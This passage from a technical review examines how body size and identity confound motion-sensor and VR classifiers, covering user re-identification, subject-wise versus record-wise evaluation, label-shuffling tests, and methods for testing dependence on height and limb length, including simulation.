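A later experiment shows more directly that people move differently when their virtual height changes. In *Unobtrusive In-Situ Measurement of Behavior Change by Deep Metric Similarity Learning*, Merz, Schach and colleagues (2025) had 22 people pick fruit from the trees and the ground in a virtual orchard. Each person did this three times, with an avatar meant to be half their height, their actual height, or one and a half times their height. Resizing the avatar made its movements inaccurate, so the researchers resized the orchard instead. The illusion was weaker than intended. On average, participants judged the short avatar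 40 cm shorter than themselves and the tall one about 55 cm taller.

The researchers trained a network on nine of the participants to judge whether two stretches of movement came from the same person. Unlike an ordinary identification program, such a network can work on people it has never seen, so they tested it on seven others. The network compared each 40-second stretch with reference recordings to identify which of the seven people was moving.

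When the stretch and the reference came from the same avatar height, the network was wrong 10% to 14% of the time. When one came from the actual-height avatar and the other from the short or tall one, it was wrong 58% of the time on average. When one came from the short avatar and the other from the tall one, it was wrong 75% of the time, not far from the 86% expected from guessing.

The participants' real arms and legs didn't change length, and the network's inputs excluded headset height, so the errors can't come from a change in measured body size. But participants did move differently, tilting their heads down by 21 degrees on average as tall avatars and 9 degrees as short ones, and raising a hand above their head more often as short avatars.

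Part of the rise in error probably comes from the time between recordings rather than from height. Each person used each avatar once, so same-height comparisons used two parts of one recording, while different-height comparisons used recordings made at different times, which makes identification harder. This doesn't explain why the error was larger between short and tall avatars than between neighbouring heights, since the order of the avatars varied from person to person. But the test group had only seven people, and accuracy varied by up to 38% when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

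### Is height enough to identify someone?

In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a program to identify 55,541 players of the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, using five minutes of recorded play per person. In other sessions, the program identified players correctly 94% of the time from 100 seconds of movement and 73% of the time from 10 seconds.

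The two features the program used most were the headset's maximum heights just before and just after the player cut a block. The next six mostly reflected how far the player's arms stretched. Nair and colleagues estimate that these eight features provide about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people. Across all 232 features, static measurements like these accounted for 23% of the program's performance and movement for 74%. Most of the rest came from how the player hit each block.

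The 12 bits seem too many for body size alone. Adult heights have a standard deviation of about 10 cm. If a headset measures height with a typical error of 1 cm, and both follow a bell curve, the information in one measurement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{10^2}{1^2}\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

which is enough to distinguish about ten people. Arm length adds less than this, because it mostly follows height. The eight features probably also capture posture and how far a player likes to reach, which are habits.

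The researchers also state in the paper's introduction that static attributes like height are enough to identify people in groups of up to 511. That figure is the size of an earlier study in which people watched 360-degree videos and hardly needed to move. In the discussion section, the researchers call the idea speculation, and they did not test a program that used only static features. The idea has some support, because accuracy in the video study fell from 95% to 20% when its researchers kept only head rotation, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023). Position therefore mattered a great deal, but a headset's position depends on how people sit or stand as well as on how tall they are.

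Evidence from a smaller group points the other way. In *A Systematic Investigation of Device Combinations and Spatial Representations*, Moore, Do and colleagues (2023) had 45 people assemble two different structures from toy pipes in virtual reality, with a break between them. A program that used only the headset's position, including its height, identified at most 42% of people when trained on one structure and tested on the other. Adding the headset's orientation raised this to between 71% and 82%. In this task, at least, height was far from enough to tell 45 people apart, and telling 511 apart would be harder.

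*Beat Saber* players also became easier to identify with practice. Those with five or fewer recordings in the dataset were noticeably harder to recognise, while accuracy was above 99.5% for those with 100 or more. The program used the same amount of training data for everyone, and practice doesn't change a player's arm length. Nair and colleagues think experienced players develop a distinctive and repeatable style.

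*Kinetic Signatures* (Liebers, Laskowski and colleagues, 2024) also compares static and dynamic components, but defines them differently. "Static" refers to tensing muscles to hold a joint still, as in climbing, and "dynamic" to muscle work that moves the joints, as in tennis. The study tried to recognise 24 people a week after a first session and reached 91% with the best combination. Activities with little static effort worked best. The same people did all the activities, so their build alone can't explain why some activities identified them better than others, though some activities may reveal build more clearly.

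### Positions and velocities

Replacing positions with velocities also removes height from the data, because a constant difference in headset height doesn't affect velocity. *Personal Identifiability and Obfuscation of User Tracking Data From VR Training Sessions* (2021) found that this change cut identification accuracy by more than half.

Later papers report that identification accuracy fell from 89% to 32% on one dataset and from 42% to 13% on another. However, Moore and colleagues, from the same research group, attribute a fall from around 90% to near 32% to the week between sessions, and write that velocities lowered accuracy further. In both accounts, velocities made identification harder, but the 89% and 32% figures may not be a clean comparison of the two kinds of feature.

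The toy-pipe study made that comparison on its own recordings. Within one session, the best accuracy was about 96% with positions and orientations and 68% with their rates of change. Between sessions, it was 82% with positions and orientations and 49% with their rates of change.

These losses can't be attributed to height alone, because velocities also leave out where people stand, how they hold their heads and how far they lean. Velocities still reflect arm length, which affects hand speed.

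With enough data, a classifier can identify people even from velocities. In *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, Nair, Miller and colleagues trained a network on 400 recordings from each of the 500 *Beat Saber* players with the most recordings in a large dataset. The network used only velocities and accelerations, and it identified all 500 people. It still did so when the researchers kept only the rates of change of one number describing the left hand's rotation. Arm length doesn't directly affect that number. The large losses in the smaller studies may therefore be due more to simple classifiers and short recordings than to how much identity depends on size.

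### Activity and gesture classifiers

An activity classifier has to handle the same change in movement that the avatars produced in the fruit pickers. To reach a box on a shelf at 170 cm, a short person has to stretch, while a tall one hardly raises an arm. Dividing the hand positions by arm length would correct the distances but not the difference in technique. That difference should matter most when the surroundings set the height of the target, and much less for a gesture like waving.

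The gain in identification accuracy for archery does not apply to classifiers that have to recognise the same action in everyone. Higher identification accuracy means that people differ more from one another, relative to how much each person varies, and this could make the shared action harder to recognise. Liebers and colleagues also always trained and tested in the same condition, so their results don't show what happens when a classifier trained on one set of proportions is tested on another.

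Their public recordings could help to answer that, as they mark the phases of each throw and shot, such as drawing the bowstring. A researcher could train a program to recognise the phases using recordings of people with their own proportions, then test it on recordings of the same people with equalised arms. Any loss of accuracy would include the effects of moving differently and playing in a separate block, but age, sex and strength would be the same.

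A login system that relies on static measures can confuse people of similar build. Suppose a shared headset unlocks for anyone whose measured height is within 2 cm of the owner's. Given the spread of heights among US men, about one man in seven would pass a randomly chosen man's check, and brothers would probably pass each other's more often. The check can also lock out the owner if they sit down or crouch. One of the archers crouched for three shots, and the researchers blamed this for errors in identifying that person.

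Using movement as well reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. When Nair, Guo and colleagues added a step to detect unfamiliar *Beat Saber* players, their program misidentified 45 of 555 unfamiliar players as known ones and wrongly rejected 37 of 555 known players.

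## How can one test whether a classifier recognises the person instead of the label?

When a classifier diagnoses a disease from gait, all of a person's recordings have the same label. A record-wise split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier can label the test recordings by recognising the person. The resulting inflated accuracy is called identity confounding. A subject-wise split prevents it by keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set.

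Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with four imaginary people who each always walk at one speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 m/s, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2 m/s. The rule "slow walkers are ill" is right about the fastest and slowest of the four and wrong about the two in between, so a subject-wise test gives an accuracy of roughly 50%. If each person supplies ten recordings and the researcher uses a record-wise split, accuracy rises to 100%, because no two people share a speed and the classifier has already seen each speed with the correct label. Walking speed would still hardly help to diagnose a fifth person.

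Saeb and colleagues then simulated patients and healthy people whose data combined an effect of the disease, stable differences between individuals, and variation from one recording to the next. In small groups, larger differences between individuals raised the subject-wise error sharply but left the record-wise error low. The same classifiers' true error, measured on ten further simulated people, was much closer to the subject-wise estimate. The gap between the two estimates narrowed as the group grew from 4 people to 32, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

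They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, and 28 of them used a record-wise split. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13% in the subject-wise ones. The papers covered different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Some researchers still use record-wise splits. *MobileNetV2 for Multiclass Neurodegenerative Gait Analysis Using Bilateral Ground Reaction Force Images* (2026) divides the gait cycles of 64 people at random and warns that the resulting accuracy does not apply to new people.

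### Shuffling diagnoses between people

A simulation can't show how much identity confounding a real dataset contains. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, offer a test that works on any dataset with one label per person:

1. Split the recordings record-wise into a training set and a test set.
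2. Train the classifier with the true diagnoses and record its test score.
3. Shuffle the diagnoses between people. All of a person's recordings get the same new diagnosis, in both the training and the test set.
4. Train a new classifier on the shuffled diagnoses and score it against the shuffled diagnoses in the test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000, and collect the scores.

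The shuffled diagnoses are unrelated to the disease, so a classifier can beat chance on them only by recognising people. The scores on these shuffled diagnoses form the reference distribution, which shows how well the classifier could do from identity alone.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), an earlier and fuller account by Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, describes two formal tests based on this distribution. The first tests whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease. Its p-value is the proportion of scores from shuffled diagnoses that are at least as high as the score from the true diagnoses.

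The second tests whether the classifier is recognising people, using the median of the scores with shuffled diagnoses. To find the median expected by chance, the researchers also shuffle the sensor features between all the recordings, so that a recording no longer contains its owner's data, and then repeat the whole procedure. This takes a lot of computing, because with 1,000 shuffles of the features and 300 shuffles of the diagnoses for each, the classifier has to be trained 300,000 times.

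Suppose the classifier gives each test recording of the four walkers the label of the training recording with the closest speed. There are six ways to assign two "ill" labels to four people, and the classifier scores 100% on all six because matching speeds is enough. The median score with shuffled diagnoses is therefore 100%, compared with about 50% when the speeds are shuffled between recordings, so the classifier is recognising people. The score with the true diagnoses is also 100%, so the p-value for the disease is 1.

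That p-value doesn't prove that speed is unrelated to the disease. If the healthy people walked at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s and the patients at 0.3 and 0.2 m/s, all six assignments would still give 100%. Once a classifier can identify everyone perfectly, a link between speed and the disease can't raise its score. Detecting that link requires a subject-wise test.

### Results on real recordings

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to data from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease did short tasks on their phones. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random recording from someone with Parkinson's above a random recording from someone without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

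A classifier trained on voice recordings from 11 patients and 11 healthy men of the same ages did no better with the true diagnoses (AUC 0.952) than with shuffled ones (median AUC 0.954). A classifier trained on finger tapping also recognised people, but it did better with the true diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.014), so it had also learned something about the disease. The scores with shuffled diagnoses were lower in larger groups (240 people for voice and 290 for tapping), as expected from Saeb's simulation.

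The voice features may reflect the recording conditions as well as the voice. A classifier can easily recognise someone who always holds the phone at the same distance in the same noisy kitchen. Similarly, a motion classifier could recognise someone who always wears the sensor in the same slightly crooked position.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to recordings of 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children, who each reached for a bottle 40 times. With a record-wise split, the classifier put every child in the correct group, even when the training data came from only four children. With a subject-wise split, it put 75% of the children in the correct group.

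When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses between children under the record-wise split, every score was above 50%, and the perfect score with the true diagnoses was not significantly higher ($p = 0.17$). The subject-wise result was significantly better than chance ($p = 0.01$), so the movements did contain information about autism that the record-wise test did not detect, much as in the second version of the four walkers.

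Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, describe a simpler check. Using brain-wave recordings from 33 people with depression and 30 without, they trained a classifier only to identify the person, then looked up that person's diagnosis. The looked-up diagnoses gave an AUC of 1.000, the same as a record-wise depression classifier, while a subject-wise one reached 0.959. This shows that recognising the person is enough to produce the perfect score, but not that the depression classifier did so.

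### Could under-fitting explain the gap?

Accuracy may also be lower under a subject-wise split because the classifier has too little to learn from, which is a form of under-fitting. If only one patient in a study drags a foot, holding that patient out removes every example of foot-dragging from the training data, and no classifier could be expected to recognise it. The subject-wise result is then too pessimistic, and the record-wise result may be about right.

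*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), by Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, is a published debate with Saeb's team. In it, Max Little objected that when people's data differ greatly, holding out a whole person makes the training and test data too different for a fair estimate. Saeb's team replied that a record-wise split on a small group would let a program "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

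If under-fitting were the only cause of the gap between record-wise and subject-wise scores, a record-wise classifier could not beat chance on shuffled diagnoses, but the voice classifier scored 0.954. Chaibub Neto and colleagues accept that under-fitting also occurred, so a subject-wise score can be too low even when the record-wise score on the same data is too high. With 22 people, the evidence that the tapping classifier could recognise the disease in new people was borderline (p = 0.055), but it became much stronger with 290. Cavallo's subject-wise accuracy rose from 61% with 20 children in the training data to 75% with 39 and showed no sign of levelling off, so a larger study would probably score higher.

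A more recent attempt to rule out under-fitting is less convincing. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) used voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. Changing only the split lowered the AUC from 0.892 to 0.693. In a related comparison, a more flexible model recovered less than half of the loss, and they concluded that the split was responsible, not the model. This makes it less likely that the original model was too simple, but Little's objection was that people were missing from the training data, which a more flexible model can't fix. The dataset includes only eight healthy people, so holding out even one substantially reduces the healthy examples available for training.

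### What can still go wrong after a subject-wise split

A subject-wise split only works if the participant numbers are right. In one set of recordings used in *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist sensors, the data for participant 48 in the test set were an exact copy of the data for participant 46 in the training set. Splitting the data by participant number would not have revealed the copy.

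Even a correctly calculated score may be high by luck. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) describes two ways researchers underestimate the role of luck. One is to treat every window as independent evidence, although many windows come from the same person. The other is to try several classifiers and report the best one as if it were the only one they tried.

Alve's remedy also uses shuffled diagnoses, but with a subject-wise split throughout. The researcher first averages the classifier's outputs for each person, so that everyone counts once however many windows they supplied. After each shuffle, the researcher repeats every step that used the labels, including dividing people into groups, adjusting settings and choosing the best classifier. The p-value is

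$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $k$ is the number that score at least as well as the true labels.

Alve checked the method by simulating people whose labels had no connection with their data. A sound test at the usual threshold should report an effect about 5% of the time. The table shows how often three methods reported one.

| Method | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
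|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every window as independent | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| Average each person's windows, then resample people | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Shuffle labels and repeat the analysis | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Every method used a subject-wise split, so identity confounding can't explain the false alarms in the first row. Adding people didn't reduce them. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 simulated studies, so the 10% in the last row is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

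In a second simulation, Alve picked the best of eight classifiers and then shuffled labels for that one alone, and 24% of the tests were false alarms. Repeating the choice after every shuffle reduced this to 4%.

*A Multi-Sensor, Multi-Movement Exploratory Study of Motion Tape Strain Data* (2026) used motion sensors to identify which of 20 people had back pain from the way they bent forward. Its classifier was 95% accurate with a subject-wise split. When the labels were shuffled 1,000 times, the scores centred on 50% and never exceeded 70%. But the shuffles covered only one combination of movement, sensors and features. If the researchers chose that combination because it scored best, its score is better compared with the best score from any combination in each shuffle, which would often be well above 50%. The 95% result might well hold up against those scores, though a 70% result might not.

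Alve also tried the method on two real datasets. Wrist movement distinguished 23 people with depression from 32 without, with an AUC of 0.928. None of 201 shuffles did as well, which gives $p = 0.005$. Phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had symptoms of depression, gave an AUC of 0.636, and 9 of 57 shuffles matched or beat it ($p = 0.17$). The classifier found only one of the seven students with symptoms. The AUC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 depending on how the students were divided into groups, so a researcher who tried only one division could have reported either a poor classifier or a fairly good one.

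### Why these tests can miss a height shortcut

The shuffling test for identity confounding doesn't apply to ordinary activity recognition, because knowing who is wearing the sensor doesn't reveal whether that person is sitting or running. Where the test does apply, it detects whether a classifier relies on identity, but not which characteristics identify the person. Height and arm length may contribute, but so may posture, shoes or the fit of the sensor.

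A classifier can also rely on height without recognising anyone. In the imaginary clinic where most patients were short and most controls were not, the height rule scored 80% even on new people. Shuffling the diagnoses between people breaks their link with both height and the disease, so the shuffled scores would centre on 50% and rarely exceed 60%. The 80% score with the true diagnoses would therefore be highly significant, even though the rule uses no signs of the disease.

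Something similar seems to have happened with a widely used public set of gait recordings. In *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (2026), a classifier that sorted people into four diagnostic groups had an average AUC of 0.832 under a subject-wise split. The researchers could not reliably distinguish this result from that of a classifier that used only five body measurements, or one that used only age and walking speed. The original classifier's most confident mistake was to label a slow walker with Parkinson's disease as having ALS, another disease of the nervous system. Huntington's disease was an exception. Adjusting for age and speed barely changed how well the classifier recognised it (0.812 before, 0.804 after), so the gait itself was probably informative for that disease.

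Researchers therefore have to deal with such traits separately. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched their patients and controls by age and included only men. Cavallo and colleagues matched the two groups of children on age, sex, IQ and height, which averaged 137.7 and 140.4 cm. Alve repeated the depression analysis without five hospital patients, whose ward routine might have affected their movements, and the AUC hardly changed.

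If matching isn't possible, the researcher can shuffle diagnoses only between people who are similar in the trait. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) describes this method for age and gender. Shuffling within age bands preserves the link between age and diagnosis, so above-chance scores on the shuffled diagnoses suggest that the data contain information about age. The bands have to be narrow, because two broad ones missed much of the effect. Height bands could be used in the same way, but the estimated size of the effect may be wrong. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) later showed that the method measures a trait's influence correctly only when the trait accounts for the entire association between the data and the diagnosis.

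## How can one test for dependence on height and arm length before deployment?

Shuffling diagnoses works only when each person has a single label, so developers of activity classifiers need tests that vary body size. They can choose whose recordings go into the training data, compare people of different sizes, or lengthen a limb in simulation.

### Measuring the volunteers

Published studies often omit the body measurements needed for this test. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, report the age range and sex of their 13 construction workers but not their heights. Measuring each person takes only a tape measure and a few minutes.

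For a wrist sensor, the developer should record height, upper arm length, forearm length, and the distance from the elbow to the sensor. That distance matters because people wear watches in different places. Sliding a watch 3 cm up the arm changes the radius of the swing by more than the standard deviation of forearm length, which was 2.0 cm among the ten adults in the study by Fridolfsson and colleagues. For walking, leg length matters more than arm length. The developer should also record age and sex, because both are correlated with height and affect how people move.

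Measuring some volunteers twice shows how large the measurement errors are. If forearm length has a standard deviation of 2 cm and tape measurements have a typical error of 1 cm, error makes up a fifth of the variance in the measurements. A true correlation of 0.30 between forearm length and classifier accuracy would then appear as about 0.27.

### Holding out the shortest and tallest people

In a body-size hold-out test, a developer trains the classifier on people within one range of height and tests it on people outside that range. In a hypothetical example, a developer has recordings of 30 women and 30 men, sets aside the 10 shortest and 10 tallest, and trains on the other 40. Average accuracy on the 20 held-out people is 71%.

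That figure is hard to interpret without a control. The developer removes 20 people at random, trains on the remaining 40, tests on the 20, and repeats this 200 times. The number removed has to match the earlier test because training on fewer people can lower accuracy by itself. Accuracy averages 80% across the random rounds, 9 points higher than the earlier figure.

Some of those 9 points may be unrelated to who was in the training data. For instance, the shortest people may also be the oldest, and harder to classify whoever is in the training group. The random rounds can show this too, because each of the 20 shortest and tallest people lands in the random test set about a third of the time, and the training group then usually includes others of similar size.

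| People tested | People missing from the training data | Average accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in turn | 20 random people | 80% |
| The 10 shortest and 10 tallest | 20 random people | 77% |
| The 10 shortest and 10 tallest | All 20 of them | 71% |

The last two rows show results for the same 20 people, with the same number of people in each training group. The 6-point difference between the rows is the loss from having nobody of their size in the training data. The other 3 points come from something else about these 20 people.

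To see how easily luck could produce a 6-point loss, the developer can calculate the same difference for each of the 200 random groups: the members' accuracy when they are all missing together, minus their average accuracy in the other rounds. If one of the 200 groups loses 6 points or more, the p-value is 2/201, or about 0.01, by the formula Alve uses for shuffled labels.

Holding out both the shortest and the tallest people keeps the sexes balanced. The 20 shortest people would be nearly all women, so removing only them would leave about 10 women and 30 men in the training group, and the test would be closer to the one Rahman and colleagues ran on sex. Removing people from both ends takes out about ten women and ten men. The developer should report results for short and tall people separately, because a cut-off that suits average bodies may fail on tall people but work for short ones. If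 the held-out people are older than the rest, the random groups should match them in age.

A test on held-out people may show no loss of accuracy because it covered too narrow a range of sizes. The arm-swing program with the 9.76 m/s² cut-off makes no mistakes on arms up to 22% longer than the volunteers'. If the tallest person in training is 176 cm and the held-out tall people average 183 cm, they are only 4% taller, so the test would miss an error that appears only beyond 22%. The held-out people have to differ from the training group as much as the most extreme future users will, which usually means recruiting by size and, for a children's product, including children.

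The developer can repeat the test with arm length in place of height, but this will mostly hold out the same people. Ranking volunteers by arm length divided by height instead picks out those whose arms are unusually long or short for their height. Lower accuracy on these volunteers would suggest that the classifier depends on arm length, although this test is less sensitive because people differ less in this ratio.

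### How many people does a regression need?

Leave-one-subject-out testing gives an accuracy for every volunteer, which the developer can relate to limb length by fitting

$$a_i = b_0 + b_1\,\ell_i + b_2\,|\ell_i - \bar{\ell}| + b_3\,\text{age}_i + b_4\,\text{sex}_i + e_i$$

Here $a_i$ is person $i$'s accuracy, $\ell_i$ is the length of the limb, $\bar{\ell}$ is its average in the training group, and $e_i$ is what the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $b_1$ measures a steady rise or fall in accuracy with length, and $b_2$ measures a drop in accuracy for both short and long limbs, which a plain correlation would miss.

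This test takes little extra work because it reuses results the developer already has, but it needs many people. The table shows the smallest correlation that reaches the 5% significance level and the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

| People | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.55 | 17% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 36% |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% |
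| 170 | 0.15 | 98% |

Accuracy among the 13 construction workers had a standard deviation of 8.3 points. In a group that small, the effect of arm length would be statistically significant only if accuracy changed by at least about 4.6 points per standard deviation of arm length, a correlation of about 0.55. A study of 13 people that reports a significant effect will probably overstate it, because weaker correlations don't reach significance.

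These figures are for a single predictor. Including sex, which overlaps heavily with height, raises the 85 people to about 170.

In *A "one-size-fits-most" walking recognition method for smartphones, smartwatches, and wearable accelerometers*, Straczkiewicz, Huang and Onnela (2022) tested a walking detector on 1,240 people from 20 public datasets. They checked whether its sensitivity, the share of normal walking it recognised, varied with age, gender, BMI, sensor location, recording conditions and dataset. BMI had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence about limb length, because dividing weight by height squared makes BMI almost unrelated to height in adults.

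The researchers checked height only by looking at plots, though a regression on height would have been easy to add. The largest difference was 0.01 over all the data but 0.21 in one dataset, where sensitivity was 0.75 at a height of 1.83 m and 0.96 at 1.63 m. With 20 datasets and four body and age measures, a large difference somewhere is not surprising.

Their analysis also shows why the regression has to account for repeated measurements. Some people wore several sensors and contributed several scores. When the regression treated these scores as independent, chest and waist sensors appeared significantly better. After the researchers added a term for each person, the effect of sensor position was no longer significant, but the effect of age became significant.

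For a detector this simple, arithmetic can replace part of the testing. The detector counts a signal as walking only if it repeats between 1.4 and 2.3 times a second. At 1.25 m/s, the walkers with 0.80 m and 1.00 m legs in the earlier example took about 2.0 and 1.7 steps a second, so both fall within this range even though their step rates depend on leg length. The two-year-olds in the study by Rygelová and colleagues averaged 2.6 steps a second, which is above it. Straczkiewicz and colleagues did not test children and warn that the range may need changing for them.

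### Removing channels

Neural networks have no such readable limits. To find out which inputs make a network depend on body size, one can remove those that change with limb length, retrain the network, and run the body-size hold-out again. In the invented example, if removing the accelerometer's amplitude features shrinks the 6-point loss to 1 point, while removing the same number of other features shrinks it only to 5, the amplitude features probably caused most of the loss.

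The test should measure how much accuracy falls for unusually short and tall people, rather than overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can depend heavily on a sensor channel for reasons unrelated to body size. In the construction study, removing the gyroscope from the trouser-pocket sensor lowered accuracy by 6.4 to 16.8 points, depending on the classifier, even though limb length doesn't affect a gyroscope's reading for a given rotation.

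Retraining is necessary because replacing a channel with zeros gives the network inputs unlike any in its training data. But the retrained network is not the one the developer plans to release, and it may have learned to get the same information from the remaining channels. The test therefore provides more information about the data than about the network that will be released.

### Can the developer find height inside the network?

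A probe is a simple model that predicts a trait from the numbers inside a trained network. The developer leaves the network unchanged, runs each volunteer's recordings through it, averages the internal features for each person, and fits a linear model that predicts height from those averages. Wang and colleagues used essentially this method to predict sex from their network's output. The probe has to predict height accurately for people who were not used to train the network or the probe, because a linear model with 128 features can match the heights of 60 people exactly even if the features are noise. It should also be more accurate than guessing the average height for the person's sex.

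A successful probe doesn't prove that the classifier uses height. Imagine a network that computes both the acceleration and the rotation speed of an arm swing but bases its label on rotation speed alone. Acceleration divided by rotation speed squared is the arm length, so for the man with the long arm a probe could calculate

$$\frac{9.92}{4.0^2} = 0.62 \text{ m}$$

The probe would be exactly right, and his arm length would still have no influence on the label.

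A probe, a model trained to predict body measurements from a classifier's features, can miss a harmful dependence on arm length. A classifier that uses only acceleration can mistake a long-armed person's slow swing for a fast one. But an acceleration of 9.92 m/s² could come from that swing or from a 0.50 m arm turning at 4.45 rad/s, so if people swing at many different speeds, the probe would predict arm length badly. Since a probe can also find height easily in a harmless classifier, its accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a classifier will fail on people with different bodies.

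A developer can partly test whether the network uses height by subtracting the part of its internal features that predicts height and counting how many labels change. That part may also contain information on sex or walking speed, so labels could change even if the network does not use height. Using height is also not always a fault, since a network may use it to correct the accelerometer reading.

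### Lengthening a limb in simulation

A simulation can change limb length while keeping everything else the same. *WIMUSim* (Oishi, Birch and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that uses four sets of parameters to calculate what an inertial sensor on a moving body would read.

| Parameter set | Contents | Role in a test of body size |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Position of each joint relative to the one before it, and each joint's range of movement | Change limb lengths |
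| Dynamics | Rotation of each joint at every moment, and the body's path through space | Keep the same, or change the timing |
| Placement | Position and orientation of each sensor relative to its joint | Change the distance from elbow to watch |
| Hardware | Constant errors and noise of each sensor | Keep the same |

Starting from the trunk, the simulator works outwards one joint at a time. For a watch, the last two steps are

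$$p_{\text{elbow}} = p_{\text{shoulder}} + R_{\text{upper arm}}\,b \qquad\qquad p_{\text{watch}} = p_{\text{elbow}} + R_{\text{forearm}}\,s$$

where $b$ runs along the upper arm, $s$ runs from the elbow to the watch, and each $R$ turns the vector to the limb's current direction. From these positions the simulator calculates the acceleration, including gravity, converts it to the watch's own axes, and adds the constant error and noise. It calculates the gyroscope reading from the change in orientation.

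The upper-arm vector $b$ belongs to the Body set, but the elbow-to-watch vector $s$ belongs to Placement. A developer who lengthens only the Body parameters therefore leaves the distance from elbow to watch unchanged. In the simulator's example arm, the upper arm is 0.27 m and the distance from elbow to watch is 0.23 m, which adds up to the 0.50 m arm of the arm-swing program. Lengthening both by 24% gives 0.62 m, and the slow swing produces 9.92 m/s², above the 9.76 cut-off. Lengthening only the upper arm gives 0.565 m and 9.04 m/s², which is below the cut-off, so the test would not reveal the error.

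In *ArmPoser*, Dev, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a system that estimates arm posture. To cover differences in arm length, they attach the virtual watch at points nearer to and further from the wrist, which varies $s$ but not $b$.

Before changing anything, the developer fits the simulator to a real person, using sensor readings and a motion-capture or video recording of the same movements. The fit starts from rough values and adjusts all four parameter sets by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error. The error is the difference between simulated and real readings plus seven penalties for problems such as implausible limb lengths, impossible joint angles, jerky movement, or a left arm much longer than the right. The developer must choose each penalty's weight, and the paper gives no standard way to do this. A fitted limb length is therefore only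 an estimate, and a tape measurement is a better starting point.

### Checks against real sensors

The main check of the simulator used recordings of one person, an author of the *WIMUSim* paper, drawing the digits 0 to 9 in the air with two real sensors stacked on the right wrist. The paper's error tables show that fitting the simulator to these recordings reduced the typical error in wrist acceleration from 2.02 to 0.135 m/s². The two real sensors differed from each other by more than that, 0.456 m/s², but the comparison favors the simulator because it was tested on the same readings it had been fitted to.

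In two harder checks, the researchers turned the upper sensor by 10 degrees in one recording and moved it 3 cm towards the elbow in another. They made the same change to the simulated sensor without refitting it to the displaced real sensor. This cut the error from 0.635 to 0.392 m/s² for the turned sensor, but only from 0.721 to 0.546 m/s² for the shifted one.

Shifting the sensor comes closest to testing limb length because it shortens the distance from elbow to sensor by about 13%. In that test, the simulator removed only a quarter of the error. Oishi and colleagues did not compare a resized body with a real person of that size. Even if the simulator had removed all the error for the shifted sensor, that would not have shown that it works for people with shorter forearms, because the same person made the movements and someone with a shorter forearm might move differently.

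Yin and colleagues come closer to such a check, though for reconstructing posture rather than recognising activities. They resized simulated bodies to heights between 0.8 and 2.0 m, trained a correction for body size on them, and tested it on recordings of ten real children aged 5 to 10 and ten adults. The correction reduced an existing system's average joint position error from 8.2 cm to 5.2 cm. Without it, the system tended to reconstruct children's squats as too shallow and their kicks as too small, because it mapped their lower accelerations to smaller adult movements. Resized bodies therefore resemble real ones closely enough to be useful, at least when the differences in size are large.

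### What happened when classifiers trained on simulated data?

A classifier tested on unrealistic simulated readings may respond to flaws in the simulation instead of to limb length. Oishi and colleagues trained the same neural network on real or simulated readings and always tested it on real ones. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

| Test | Real training data | Simulated, fitted | Simulated, not fitted |
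|---|---|---|---|
| 33 fitness exercises, new people | 67.8 | 69.3 | 52.4 |
| 33 fitness exercises, sensors placed by the wearers | 60.2 | 59.1 | 43.9 |
| 8 everyday activities, new person | 78.4 | 79.9 | 20.4 |

Fitted data were about as good as real data, and unfitted data were much worse. The last row is based on one test person, so simulation's small advantage there means nothing, but the drop to 20.4 is too large to dismiss. The body movements in that row came from video, and tracking errors made the unfitted readings nearly useless.

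The researchers then combined body, movement, sensor placement and hardware parameters from different people. Three people yield 81 combinations. Adding the mixed data to the real data raised macro-F1 by about 6 points on the fitness exercises and 12 on the everyday activities. Body size may have contributed to these gains, but all four sets of parameters changed at once, so its effect can't be isolated.

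They also created training data for each wearer by combining that person's body, sensor placement and hardware with everyone's movements. Average macro-F1 rose from 84.9 to 88.8, and scores improved for 8 of 11 people. They took the sensor placement from the test recordings, so the gain is too optimistic, and body size was again not the only thing that changed.

The follow-up study *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* (Oishi, Birch and colleagues, 2025) varied movement, placement and hardware one at a time but did not vary the Body set.

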